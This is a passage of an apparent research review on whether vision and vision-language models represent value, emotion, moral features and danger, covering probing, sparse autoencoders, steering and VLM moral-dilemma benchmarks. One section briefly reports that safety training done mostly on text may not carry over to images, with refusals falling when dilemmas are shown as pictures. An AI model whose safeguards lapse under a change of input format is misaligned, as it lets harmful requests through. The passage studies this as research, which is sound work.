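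Conwell and colleagues came closest to such a test when they fitted regressions to one kind of picture and tried them on another. A regression fitted to landscapes in one image set predicted the beauty of landscapes in the other with a correlation of about 0.46, but one fitted to faces reached only 0.055 on the OASIS photographs. If the networks had a single direction for beauty, the regression fitted to faces should have captured at least some of it. The result suggests that much of what predicts beauty in these networks is specific to the picture's subject, but it isn't conclusive, because a regression fitted only to faces may rely on features that vary only among faces.

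People seem to group things by value more than these networks do. Mentec asked 149 people how similar 120 everyday objects were and how much they liked each one, and compared their answers with activations in object-recognition networks. How much people liked the objects influenced which ones they judged to be alike, and perceptual features did not fully account for this.

### Applying the six tests

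Image-only networks pass the readout test, at least for average ratings of still photographs. Researchers can predict ratings of new images from the networks' activations, and untrained networks and simple visual features do much worse. Still photographs leave out movement, which matters a great deal for danger. Thieu (2025), in *The human superior colliculus encodes looming*, found that the superior colliculus, part of the midbrain, responds both to approaching objects and to features that do not move, and that both kinds of signal are related to how afraid people say they feel. A network's activations could predict ratings of a photograph of a knife well without encoding that the knife is getting closer to a hand.

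No experiment has shown that these networks pass the use test, because the lesions changed only the behaviour of an added readout. The advantage of deep layers also makes a pass harder to show, since only a small part of the network comes after them and could use the information in them.

There is some evidence for a fine grain. The activations of networks trained on ImageNet's labels can be used to rank faces and landscapes by beauty, even though the labels contain no such rankings. However, the predicted rating is a weighted sum of thousands of activations, so it will vary smoothly even if no single state in the network does. The grain test requires a particular state that varies with beauty, and nobody has isolated one.

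Limited recombination remains untested. The regression for faces failed on other pictures, but one would expect this whether the networks lacked only a general concept of beauty to apply to both or had no representation of beauty at all. The limits that Beck predicts for analogue states concern comparisons between nearby amounts, which these experiments did not examine.

The networks best meet the criterion of independence from words. Those trained without labels never processed the word "beautiful", or even "sunset", yet they supported predictions as well as those trained with labels. Any implicit categories they formed did not come from words, but might still count as concepts on a minimal view such as Churchland's.

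The evidence is weakest for the value test because pleasant and unpleasant photographs usually show different things. Researchers could instead compare pairs of pictures that show the same object with a different significance, such as a snake on a footpath and the same snake behind glass, or a real wound and stage make-up with a film crew in view. They would first need to confirm that people's ratings differ within each pair. They could then fit a readout to ordinary photographs, leaving out snakes and wounds, and test whether its predictions for the pairs change in the same direction as people's ratings.

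## Does training on language turn these features into concepts?

The word "accident" can describe both a photograph of a wrecked car and a cartoon of a plane crash, although the two don't look much alike. Networks trained only on images never encounter such words, and there is little evidence that they group things by value as well as by appearance. Training on captions or other text rewards a model for connecting scenes that people describe in the same way. The resulting features might be closer to concepts or might just respond to a wider range of pictures.

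### One feature for accidents

Stevens and colleagues compared CLIP, which learned from captions, with DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They trained an SAE on each network's activations from the eleventh of its twelve layers. They chose which features to examine by selecting part of a picture, such as a bird's wing, and noting which features were most active there.

The accident feature, which responded to both photographs and cartoons of crashes, came from CLIP. The closest feature in DINOv2 responded less reliably to these pictures, and the photographs that activated it most did not fit the idea of a crash. DINOv2 had separate features for visual details such as crumpled metal. The contrast was similar for countries. One CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest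 DINOv2 feature also responded to Brazilian pictures, but the photographs that activated it most showed lamps.

Stevens and colleagues suggest that captions led CLIP to connect pictures that look different but mean similar things. This is plausible, but CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from different images, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of language. The SLIP networks, which differ in their use of captions but not in their images, would allow a fairer test. Stevens and colleagues also started their search from groupings in CLIP, so they could not have found any that only DINOv2 makes.

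DINOv2 might also represent accidents through several features together. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched SAE features to people's annotations of birds and everyday scenes. In SAEs trained on CLIP, small groups of features matched the annotations better than the best single feature. So the lack of a single accident feature in DINOv2's SAE does not show that DINOv2 represents crashes as unrelated. Researchers could test whether it represents them as related by training a probe on photographs of crashes and testing it on cartoons.

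It is also unclear what CLIP does with its accident feature. Stevens and colleagues tested some other features by suppressing them. When they suppressed "blue feathers" in a picture of a blue jay, a bird classifier they trained on CLIP's output changed its answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. They did not suppress the accident feature, so the evidence for it is the pictures that activate it.

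Those pictures include damaged metal in general, so the feature might respond as strongly to a car in a scrapyard as to one that has just crashed. Even if it responded only to accidents, recognising them in many different pictures would not be enough to meet Evans's constraint, which requires being able to use a concept in many different thoughts. An animal might recognise a predator both in the flesh and in a drawing without being able to think about predators in any other way. One could test CLIP by showing it a picture of a wrecked car beside an intact bicycle. If it had a concept of an accident that it could apply to either object, it should match the picture to "a wrecked car and an intact bicycle" and not to "an intact car and a wrecked bicycle".

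### Emotion directions in vision-language models

A VLM can write about images, so researchers can test whether a feature affects its judgements. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in three VLMs. The study used three sets of short stories, two collections of photographs of faces, and two sets of synthetic images, one of portraits and one of scenes meant to evoke emotions.

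For each source, they averaged a model's activations over the examples of each emotion and subtracted the average for all six emotions. They then removed directions that also varied among neutral examples, which left one vector per emotion. The activations came from about two-thirds of the way through the model, where the language model is already processing the image and the words together.

The main direction along which the six vectors differed accounted for 30 to 46 per cent of the variation among them. An emotion's position along this direction matched human ratings of its valence fairly consistently. The match between the next direction and arousal varied much more from source to source. These correlations rest on only six emotions, four of them clearly unpleasant and only happiness clearly pleasant, so the match with valence may show little more than that the models separate happiness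 from the rest.

Xing and colleagues then used cosine similarity to compare vectors from stories with vectors from images. This measure is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the same emotion in the same model, the similarity was 0.15 to 0.31. That is low, but two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost always have a similarity very close to 0.

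The relations among the emotions carried over better than the individual vectors did. Xing and colleagues found the rotation that best lined up five of the text vectors with their image counterparts, then applied it to the sixth emotion. For three of the four image sources, the similarity for the sixth emotion was 0.29 to 0.53, higher than chance in every comparison. For RAF-DB, a collection of face photographs, it was only 0.08 to 0.21. Vectors from RAF-DB placed disgust closer to happiness and fear closer to anger, whereas the other sources more often paired disgust with anger and fear with surprise. In general, changing the image source altered the relations among the emotions more than changing the model did, so a vector called "disgust" partly reflects the pictures that researchers chose.

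Steering gives stronger evidence that stories and pictures engage something in common. Xing and colleagues added an emotion's image vector to the activations of one model, Qwen3-VL, as it processed a photograph of a face. The log-probability that it named that emotion rose by 4.96 on average, roughly a 140-fold increase in probability, while the other emotions became less likely. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Vectors from stories worked about as well as vectors from images, even though the two pointed in rather different directions.

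The effect was also fairly specific. On RAF-DB, steering changed the emotion the model named for 47 per cent of the pictures, but the gender it named for only 2 per cent. Steering also shifted judgements about whether a scene was safe. Removing the part of the activations spanned by the six vectors impaired emotion recognition much more than removing a random part of the same size, which suggests that the model normally uses these directions.

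In *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the order in which this happens. They used an image editor to make emotional pictures neutral while keeping the rest of the content, then measured how a smaller Qwen3-VL model's activations differed between the two versions. Adding this difference back in the middle layers affected the model's descriptions most. In those layers, attention heads (components that move information between positions in the sequence) gathered emotional cues from the picture, with different heads for different emotions. In deeper layers, heads shared across all the emotions helped turn these cues into a description.

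A VLM may register an emotional cue several layers before it produces a word for that cue. This does not show that the earlier state is nonconceptual, because a person can also apply a concept before saying the word. The cues also collect at the token positions of the user's question, so language is already involved.

Most of these experiments concern faces, but recognising that a woman in a photograph looks afraid is different from perceiving that something is dangerous. She might be watching a film, and someone facing a real threat might smile. The synthetic scenes come closer to the question of value, but the steering tests used faces. The vectors are good candidates for concepts of emotions, but it is less clear that they represent what those emotions are about.

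### A common axis of valence

In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) looked for valence itself, with a method that needs no pleasantness ratings. For images, Radwan took about 50 pictures for each of eight emotions, such as joy, anger and tenderness, and about 50 neutral ones. Radwan then averaged CLIP's activations within each category, which gave nine points. The valence axis is the direction along which these points spread out most.

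The position of a new image along this axis correlated with people's valence ratings at *r* = 0.636 across 11,811 images, while no random direction did better than 0.112. The axis therefore accounted for about 40 per cent of the variance in the ratings, compared with about 66 per cent for a regression trained on ratings. This is notably good for a single direction found without any ratings, though someone still had to sort the pictures by emotion.

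Radwan found similar axes for text, sound and recordings of brain activity, but overstates the networks' independence by describing them as sharing no pretraining. CLIP's image encoder learned alongside a text encoder, and the audio network also learned by matching sounds with descriptions. For brain activity, the method scored only 0.512 without valence labels, where chance is 0.5, so Radwan used labels to find that axis. The results therefore do not show that valence emerges in a network that has never learned from language, and DINOv2 would be a better test of this.

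Radwan also reports that a classifier trained only on text could sort images by valence. It takes an item's position *s* on the axis for its own network and computes

σ(*as* + *b*)

where σ is a function that always rises, and *a* and *b* come from the text data. The score for this test, the area under the curve or AUC, is the chance that a pleasant item ranks above an unpleasant one. If *a* is positive, the formula leaves the ranking exactly as it was. The AUC of 0.961 for images therefore shows that the image axis already ranked the images well. Text contributed at most the choice of which end counts as pleasant.

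Removing the axis from three language models lowered their accuracy at classifying the sentiment of sentences by 5.5 to 37.2 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 1 point on average. This supports the claim that those models use valence when they read, but it does not show what CLIP does with valence in pictures.

### Moral structure in pictures and in words

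Moral features are a harder test because wrongness often depends on facts that a picture leaves out. Much of this research uses Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into five areas: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *MoralCLIP* (Condez, Tavares and Magalhães, 2025) tested whether CLIP treats pictures with the same moral content as similar. For each picture, the researchers ranked the others by how close CLIP placed them to it, then checked whether those sharing a moral label came near the top.

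Ordinary CLIP scored 42 per cent on this ranking test. Further training on morally charged pictures and captions, without the moral labels, raised the score only to 43 per cent. When the researchers also trained the network to place pictures and captions with matching moral labels closer together, the best version of the resulting model, MoralCLIP, reached 72 per cent. Given a black-and-white photograph of a handshake, ordinary CLIP retrieved other black-and-white pictures, while MoralCLIP retrieved pictures of people working together and of a dog with its companion.

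Condez and colleagues conclude that moral understanding needs explicit guidance and does not emerge from general training on images and captions. But their test measures overall similarity, which partly depends on colour, subject and setting. CLIP could place two black-and-white images of handshakes close together even if it represents harm along a direction that a probe would find.

Their own method gives some reason to think that it does. They labeled most of their training pictures with a classifier built from CLIP's image encoder, retraining only the last layer and adding a small output module for each foundation. On a sample of 200 pictures, the classifier's labels for care agreed moderately with those of most human annotators (0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For authority, agreement was only 0.02. CLIP may therefore carry usable information about visible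 suffering or kindness, but much less about whether someone is defying a legitimate authority. People also agreed only weakly with one another about the pictures, especially on fairness, so the labels limit how well any model could do.

Language models that have never processed an image separate the moral foundations. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction for each foundation from about 200 short scenarios, then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. All five directions separated the relevant posts from others in all seven base models, which had learned only to predict text. Some of the separation was weak, since an AUC of 0.55 was enough to count. But steering along the directions also shifted the models' answers to a moral questionnaire in the expected way in 68 of 70 cases, counting versions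 with further training.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that probes for six foundations (the five above and liberty) pointed in different directions but shared a common component. Their average cosine similarity was 0.26, versus 0.013 for a comparable set of non-moral topics. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open the possibility that the common component is emotional charge rather than morality.

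Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas, such as a nurse breaking protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain, which sets care against authority. The directions for care and authority together accounted for part of this dilemma's direction, but most of it was specific to the conflict. On average across the dilemmas, the matching pair of directions accounted for 2.7 times as much as a mismatched pair. This is some evidence of reusable moral elements, which concepts require, but the probes do not show whether the model can reason with them.

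These results suggest that text is enough to produce some moral structure. They do not show that images are insufficient, because the studies of language models fitted a direction to labelled examples, while Condez and colleagues judged ordinary CLIP by overall similarity. Training the same kind of probe on CLIP and DINOv2 would make the comparison fairer. The kind of language probably matters too. A caption usually describes what is in a picture, whereas language models' training text is full of people blaming, excusing and arguing with one another.

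### Features without names

Researchers named the features in these studies, usually after looking at the pictures that activated them most. A name such as "accident" can suggest more than the feature detects. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, point out that a feature labelled "dog" might respond to a whole dog or only to fur. To check, they shift the edges of a picture by one patch and see whether the feature stays active in the same places. A feature that responds to fur should stay active where the fur is, while the activation of one that depends on the wider scene may move.

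Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, avoid some of this guesswork. They trained a version of CLIP whose output consists of 55,296 mostly inactive features. Most of the features respond to both pictures and words, so the team could name each one after the words that activated it most, from a list of 98,619. However, a feature they call "British" responded to pictures of currency, buildings and food, but in text it responded mainly to the names of cities.

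Ordinary CLIP seems to be different. Papadimitriou and colleagues, cited by Qin and colleagues, trained SAEs on CLIP's representations of images and text and found that most features were active only for images or only for text. This is evidence against the idea that learning from captions automatically gives a network features that respond to both, although an SAE may also split up something that CLIP represents as one feature.

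The share of features without a reliable label is hard to estimate. In two SAEs for ordinary CLIP, only 41 and 45 per cent of the features were active on at least two of the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The rest could not be labelled reliably from those photographs, though other pictures might have activated them. Klotz and colleagues started from labels and looked for matching features, so their scores do not measure how many features lack a label. They found that SAE features captured less about the labelled attributes than a probe trained on the original activations.

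They also checked labels by editing a picture to change only one thing, such as making a bird's plain belly striped, and seeing whether the matching features responded. In one type of SAE, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, but their features responded less well to these edits. A feature can therefore fit its label across thousands of photographs because it responds to something that usually appears with the labelled property.

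Whether people can name a feature doesn't determine whether it is conceptual for the model. English has no single word for objects that are about to tip over, but a robot might use a feature for them when planning where to put a cup, a ladder or a child's chair, and the feature would then be working as a concept. A feature for redness in an image-only network is easy to name, but the network may be unable to do anything with it that requires a concept. Features may also go unnamed because the SAE is poor or there are too few pictures. The number of unnamed features is therefore weak evidence of how much nonconceptual content a model has.

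### How the features do on the six tests

The table applies the six tests to the three kinds of feature in language-trained models that come closest to representing value in pictures.

| Test | Accident feature in CLIP | Valence axis in CLIP | Emotion vectors in VLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | Active for crashes in several visual styles | Correlates with ratings of new images | Pick out images of the right emotion |
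| Use | Untested | Untested for images | Adding or removing them changes emotion judgements |
| Grain | Untested | Graded, but untested within one kind of scene | Built from six broad categories |
| Limited recombination | Untested | Untested | Little sign of a limit between stories and pictures |
| Independence from words | Captions shaped the network | Captions shaped the network | Vectors from stories have similar effects |
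| Value | Also responds to damaged metal | May follow what the picture shows | Mostly concern emotions in faces |

The emotion vectors are the strongest evidence that a model represents and uses something related to value, but they are also the least independent of words, so they look more like concepts than like nonconceptual states. Image-only networks have states that are independent of words, but nobody has shown that the networks use them to represent value.

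Training on language may also add concepts without removing nonconceptual states from a VLM's vision encoder, such as a graded state that tracks how threatening a face looks. Xing and colleagues took their vectors from inside the language model, so their experiments cannot show whether the encoder has such a state. Researchers could look for one by training a probe on the encoder's output to predict small differences in how angry each face looks to people. They could then check whether those differences affect the VLM's answers when it uses the same word for all the faces.

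The language-model part of the VLM needs a test of recombination, like the swap proposed earlier for the knife and the pan. Xing and colleagues added each vector at every position in the image, which would make the whole picture seem angrier. Researchers could instead use a photograph of two people, adding the anger vector at the positions showing one person and the fear vector at the positions showing the other. They could then swap the vectors and check whether the VLM's predictions about what each person would do next changed to match.

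## Does a model judge harm differently when it sees a scene instead of reading about it?

Several studies from 2026 found that VLMs often judge harm differently when they see a situation than when they read about it. Emotion vectors from stories and from pictures have similar effects in these models, so reading and seeing may engage some of the same internal states. The difference in verdicts suggests that the models don't judge harm using only what the two have in common.

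### One dilemma in three forms

The most controlled comparison is in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built the Moral Dilemma Simulation, a program that writes moral dilemmas and draws them in the style of a simple video game. It produced 84,240 examples from 23 dilemmas, including the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. They could change one thing at a time, such as how many people would survive or whether the person deciding would benefit.

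Each model received the dilemmas in three forms. The first was a short written description, and the second was a picture of the scene with that description printed in it. In the third, the model captioned the picture and copied out the printed text, then decided using only what it had written. In all three, it had to answer with only yes or no.

The caption controls for details in the picture that a short description leaves out. If a model's answer changes between the description and the caption, the extra detail probably made the difference. If it changes between the caption and the picture, the switch from text to image is probably the cause, since the information is roughly the same.

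One experiment varied only the ratio of lives saved to lives lost in its dilemmas, from 1:10 to 10:1. With text, LLaMA-3.2-90B's probability of choosing to act rose from 0.1 at the worst ratio to 0.6 at the best. With pictures, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B's probability of choosing to act was near 0.1 with text and near 1.0 with pictures. Most models responded to captions much as they did to text.

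The two models failed in different ways. LLaMA stopped responding to the number of lives at stake, while LLaVA became far more willing to act in general. The study's appendix shows that LLaVA's answers hardly depended on the ratio even in text, so pictures did not cause that insensitivity. LLaVA might simply tend to say yes to questions about pictures. Researchers could check this by rewording the question so that "no" means acting.

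Pictures also weakened some moral constraints. When acting meant harming one person as a means of saving others, LLaMA's log odds of acting fell by 0.42 with text and 0.24 with captions, but rose by 0.06 with pictures. Personal benefit lowered LLaVA's log odds of acting by 0.17 with text but raised them by 0.46 with pictures. In most models, preferences for saving humans over animals, or the young over the old, nearly disappeared with pictures.

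Some models changed less. Gemini-2.5-flash was about as sensitive to the number of lives when shown pictures as when given text, and Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Do newer models do the same?

Three of the six models that Yang and colleagues tested (LLaVA, LLaMA and GPT-4o-mini) came out in 2024, and the other three in 2025. All six are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

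Wang, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *ValueGround*, tested some newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The models had to choose which of two answers to a survey question about values better matched the views of people in a given country. Six models averaged 72.8 per cent accuracy when the answers were in words, but 62.6 per cent when the answers were closely matched pictures without text. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 70.2 per cent with pictures. However, this task measures how well a model identifies other people's values, so a model could do badly on it without its own judgements of harm changing.

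*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a scene from the video game *Detroit: Become Human* in which an android can obtain vital information by shooting another android. By a lenient statistical standard, nine of twelve models chose differently in the full game scene than in a short written version. GPT-4.1 mini went from always shooting to never shooting. Seeing the scene generally made these models less willing to harm, whereas it had the opposite effect on LLaVA.

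The full scene also adds dialogue and a history of earlier events, so Li and colleagues tested some of the additions separately. OpenAI's o3 chose to shoot in 87.3 per cent of trials with the short text, 64.2 per cent with added dialogue and 40.2 per cent with added images. For GPT-4o, images lowered the figure from 22.9 to 0.2 per cent, but dialogue alone lowered it to 0.1 per cent, so words were enough to produce the whole change.

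A model can also be right to change its verdict when it sees a picture, because the picture may show something that excuses the action or makes it worse. *MM-SCALE* (2026), a benchmark that pairs pictures with written actions, is based on this observation. Shouting at a child, for example, is easier to excuse if the picture shows her stepping into traffic. The Moral Dilemma Simulation mostly avoids this problem by keeping the situation the same in all three forms, so changes of verdict there are harder to defend as reasonable responses to new information.

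### Intuition, or trouble using pictures?

Yang and colleagues explain their results with dual-process theory, which holds that people have both fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. They propose that pictures activate something like intuition in VLMs, which overrides the more careful reasoning that text produces. If they are right, VLMs could have an evaluative response to images that bypasses their usual moral reasoning, which is roughly what a nonconceptualist would look for.

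The loss of sensitivity to numbers fits this account, but the loss of moral constraints does not. In the version of dual-process theory that Yang and colleagues describe, intuition makes people recoil from harming someone directly, and deliberation lets them accept harm for the greater good. If LLaVA had become more intuitive, it should have been more reluctant to act, but it acted almost every time.

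It is also unclear whether the models deliberated in text, since they had to answer with a single word. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared five newer models with their reasoning mode on and off (or nearly off) across 100 written moral scenarios. The yes-or-no verdict changed in only 1 to 9 per cent of them, which gives little support to the idea that careful verdicts on text depend on step-by-step deliberation. The test is not decisive, because reasoning seemed to bring the models closer to agreement on the 21 scenarios they disagreed about, and some models reasoned very little even with the mode on.

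A simpler explanation is that the models use information less well when it comes from an image. Yang and colleagues argue against this on the grounds that the models could copy out the text in the pictures, with at least 95 per cent similarity in the experiment on numbers of lives. (In the separate trolley experiment, GPT-4o-mini managed only 67 per cent, partly because a refusal counted as a failure.)

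However, a model can read a text and still use it poorly. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave school mathematics problems to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model also included in Yang and colleagues' study. It solved 93.6 per cent of them as ordinary text but only 30.7 per cent as pictures of the same text. When it transcribed the picture first and worked from that, it solved 94.8 per cent. This is the same pattern as between captions and pictures in the dilemmas, but here it appears in problems with no moral content.

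In the mathematics problems, the main cause was that the model wrote much less when it saw a picture, averaging 32 characters instead of 617. That cannot explain the dilemma results, because every answer there was one word. GPT-5.2 did about equally well on the mathematics in both forms, so not all VLMs have this problem. *TokenSwap* (2026), which replaced words in questions with images, found a gap of 4.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and up to 47.4 per cent for weaker models. Adding blank images to the original text made almost no difference, so the extra length of the input did not cause the gap.

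Wang and colleagues' models remained less accurate with pictures even when they correctly identified which answer each picture stood for. This suggests that part of the difficulty is connecting a picture's meaning with what the models had learned about the country.

The drawing style might also matter, because the dilemmas all used one video-game style, which may be rare in the models' training data. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font alone could shift accuracy by up to 38 percentage points, and that models often did better with pages from real scientific papers than with the same content as plain text.

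Yang and colleagues also suggest that developers have done most safety training on text, so its effects do not carry over to images. They point to Gemini-2.5-flash, which refused to answer less often when it saw the dilemmas than when it read them. But refusals were rare in both cases, falling from 1.06 per cent with text to 0.51 per cent with pictures in the largest set of dilemmas. LLaVA fits this explanation even less well. Its responses changed the most with pictures, yet Yang and colleagues chose it as an example of a model with little safety training, so there was little training for a picture to bypass.

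These explanations could all be partly true, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Pictures trigger an intuition-like response | Letting the model reason before it answers closes the gap on moral questions but not on equally hard neutral ones |
| The model uses images less well | It also does badly on neutral questions about the same picture, such as whether acting would save more people than it kills |
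| The drawing style is unfamiliar | The gap shrinks when photographs show the same dilemmas |
| Safety training was mostly on text | The gap is small before safety training and grows after it |

Researchers could also separate the effect of the scene from that of the writing in it, either by printing the dilemma on a blank background or by showing the scene without writing and supplying the dilemma as ordinary text. If the blank background flattened LLaMA's responses as much as the full picture did, seeing the people at risk would not be the cause. For now, difficulty in using images seems the best explanation of the lost sensitivity to numbers, because the same thing happens in mathematics and the larger Qwen model is less affected. It is still unclear why LLaVA became so likely to act.

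### Better detection or a lower bar

LLaMA's loss of sensitivity and LLaVA's general willingness to act correspond to two quantities in signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing decisions made on uncertain evidence. *Sensitivity* is how well someone can tell hazards from harmless things, and the *decision criterion* is how much evidence they require before calling something a hazard.

Suppose a model looks at 100 dangerous kitchens and 100 safe ones. It flags 50 of the dangerous kitchens and, wrongly, 16 of the safe ones. Its hit rate *H* is 0.50 and its false-alarm rate *F* is 0.16. Sensitivity (*d′*) and the criterion (*c*) are then

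*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A proportion of 0.50 is at the centre, so *z* is 0, while 0.16 is about one standard deviation below it, so *z* is −1. This gives *d′* = 0 − (−1) = 1 and *c* = −½ (0 − 1) = 0.5. The table compares this model with two altered versions.

| Version | Dangerous kitchens flagged | Safe kitchens flagged | *d′* | *c* |
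|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 16 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lower criterion | 84 | 50 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Better detection | 69 | 7 | 2 | 0.5 |

The version with the lower criterion finds the most hazards because it labels kitchens dangerous more often, but it distinguishes dangerous kitchens from safe ones no better than the original does. Someone who counted only the hazards it found would mistake the change for better perception.

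### Adding fear to a building inspector

In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) used this distinction to study whether an emotional state inside a VLM affects its judgements of danger. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from 2025, inspected photographs of buildings after an earthquake and marked each building Green (safe to enter), Yellow (restricted) or Red (unsafe). It first wrote a structured description of the damage, then chose a colour based on that description, similar past cases and inspection rules.

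To look for emotion in the model, Zhou first used photographs of people in everyday scenes, excluding any that showed damaged buildings or disasters. The model had to classify each scene as conveying happiness, sadness, fear or none of these. Regressions on its activations explained 72.9 per cent of the variation in people's valence ratings but only 29.7 per cent of the variation in their arousal ratings. Valence was easiest to predict from layer 22 of 28, and arousal from layer 26. In the object-recognition networks described earlier, arousal was slightly easier to predict than valence. Language may make the difference between good and bad more prominent, although the two studies used different photographs.

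Next, Zhou ranked individual neurons by four measures of how selectively they responded to an emotion. For fear, these included how much more active a neuron was for frightening scenes than for neutral ones, and how often it was among the most active 1 per cent in its layer. The four rankings had almost no top neurons in common. Zhou kept the 256 neurons with the best average rank across the four.

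Switching these neurons off lowered the share of frightening scenes that the model recognised by 12.9 percentage points, or nine photographs out of 70. Its recognition of the other classes hardly changed. Switching off random neurons, equally active neurons from the same layers, or neurons selected using shuffled emotion labels had almost no effect, so the original selection had found something specific to fear.

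Zhou also computed a fear direction in layers 22 to 24 by subtracting the average activations for neutral scenes from those for frightening ones. Adding half of this difference to the model's activations while it inspected buildings greatly changed its judgements.

| Steering | Unsafe buildings marked Red (of 37) | Other buildings marked Red (of 28) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
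| Fear added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random direction added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

(The calculation adjusts the rates slightly, because *z* is infinite for a rate of 0.) A happiness direction of the same relative strength led the model to catch only one more unsafe building.

Adding fear therefore made the model mark far more buildings as unsafe, without making it better at telling which ones were unsafe. Sensitivity appears to have fallen, but if the unsteered model had wrongly marked just one building Red, its *d′* by the same formula would have been about 1.03, the same as with fear added. The change in criterion would still have been large.

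Zhou concludes that fear lowered the model's threshold for acting on evidence it already had. But *c* is calculated only from the final answers, so it would also fall if fear made every building look worse to the model.

Steering the two stages separately helps to distinguish these possibilities. Adding fear only while the model described the damage produced 94 per cent of the increase in correct Red markings. Adding it only while the model chose a colour from an unchanged description produced 6 per cent, or one building. So fear changed what the model wrote about the photographs, but hardly affected how much damage it had to read about before choosing Red.

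The average severity of the damage in the descriptions went up both when Zhou added fear and when Zhou subtracted it, even though the model marked nothing Red after the subtraction. Steering also changed the construction type the model gave for more than half of the buildings, so the descriptions did not just become more alarming. Something in them led to the change in colour, but it is not yet clear what.

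The 256 fear neurons do not seem to be involved. Switching them off or amplifying them made almost no difference to the inspections, although the model needed them to recognise frightening scenes. The direction may represent something broader than fear, such as unpleasantness. Zhou planned to compare it with a sadness direction, but every one strong enough to test made the model answer "sadness" to nearly everything. The study covered only 65 buildings and one model, so it is unclear how general the effect is.

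### Is any of this evaluation without concepts?

Neither study shows that a VLM evaluates harm without using concepts. The Moral Dilemma Simulation shows that some models' verdicts depend on the format of the input, but a model could use concepts in every format and still give different verdicts. A person who has to decipher a dilemma in bad handwriting might lose track of the numbers and give a different answer, while still thinking about death, rescue and blame. The pictures also included the dilemma as text, so the models read about the harm as well as seeing it.

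Zhou's experiment comes closer, because Zhou changed an internal state and found an effect on judgements about a different subject. But Zhou derived the fear direction from the language model's late layers, just after asking it to choose between emotion words, so the direction could easily be part of a concept of fear or threat. If anything, its effect on judgements about buildings as well as scenes of people suggests the generality one would expect of a concept, though a crude bias towards bad outcomes would also affect both.

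It is also unclear whether the model uses this direction when nobody is steering it. Subtracting fear eliminated the Red markings, but subtracting a fixed amount can push activations beyond their normal range. A better test would remove only as much of the direction as is present in the model's activations for each building, then check whether the model misses more unsafe buildings.

Even if the result were positive, the two-stage design would miss any evaluation that the model didn't put into words, because the photographs affect the final choice of colour only through the written description. To look for such an evaluation, researchers could have the model judge the photographs directly, then compare buildings that it describes in the same way but judges differently. If a building's position along the fear direction predicted the verdict in those cases, the model would be relying on a graded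 sense of threat that its descriptions leave out.

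## Do robot models register danger, and does it change what they do?

A robot can respond to a hazard without describing it, for example by slowing down or pulling its arm back. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are therefore a good place to look for evaluations that affect behaviour without being put into words. Researchers have found many states in VLAs that concern movement and objects, but much less evidence of one that concerns danger. In most tests so far, the robots carried on with their task when harm was visible or likely.

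### States that control movement

Some neurons in VLAs link words to ways of moving. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found them by working out which words each neuron made more likely. This is possible because a VLA inherits its vocabulary from a language model. They held groups of related neurons at a fixed level while the robot worked. In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved 28 per cent further on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. On a physical arm running another VLA, the "low" neurons lowered the gripper's path, but the "high" neurons made little difference. Because these neurons make both a word and the matching movement more likely, they look more like concepts than nonconceptual states.

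Buurmeijer and colleagues trained linear probes to read the gripper's position from the activations of four VLAs, and the probes explained 81 to 100 per cent of its variation. When the researchers pushed the activations further along a probe's direction, the proposed movement generally changed more.

They also steered π0.5's choice between a safe and an unsafe object. Without steering, the robot chose a banana rather than a metal fork for a blender in 52 per cent of 50 trials, and a glass bowl rather than a plastic one for an oven in 48 per cent. With steering, it chose the safe object every time. The unsteered robot chose at about chance level, so if anything inside it registered that a fork should not go in a blender, that had no visible effect on its choices. The steering also does not show that π0.5 represents safety, because the researchers fitted the steering direction to trials labelled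 by which object the robot had picked up, and the direction may only distinguish bananas from forks.

Other states concern the scene and the stage of the task. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes probes that test whether one object is behind or inside another and whether the robot has grasped something. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) partly recovered from OpenVLA's activations how the scene changes from one moment to the next.

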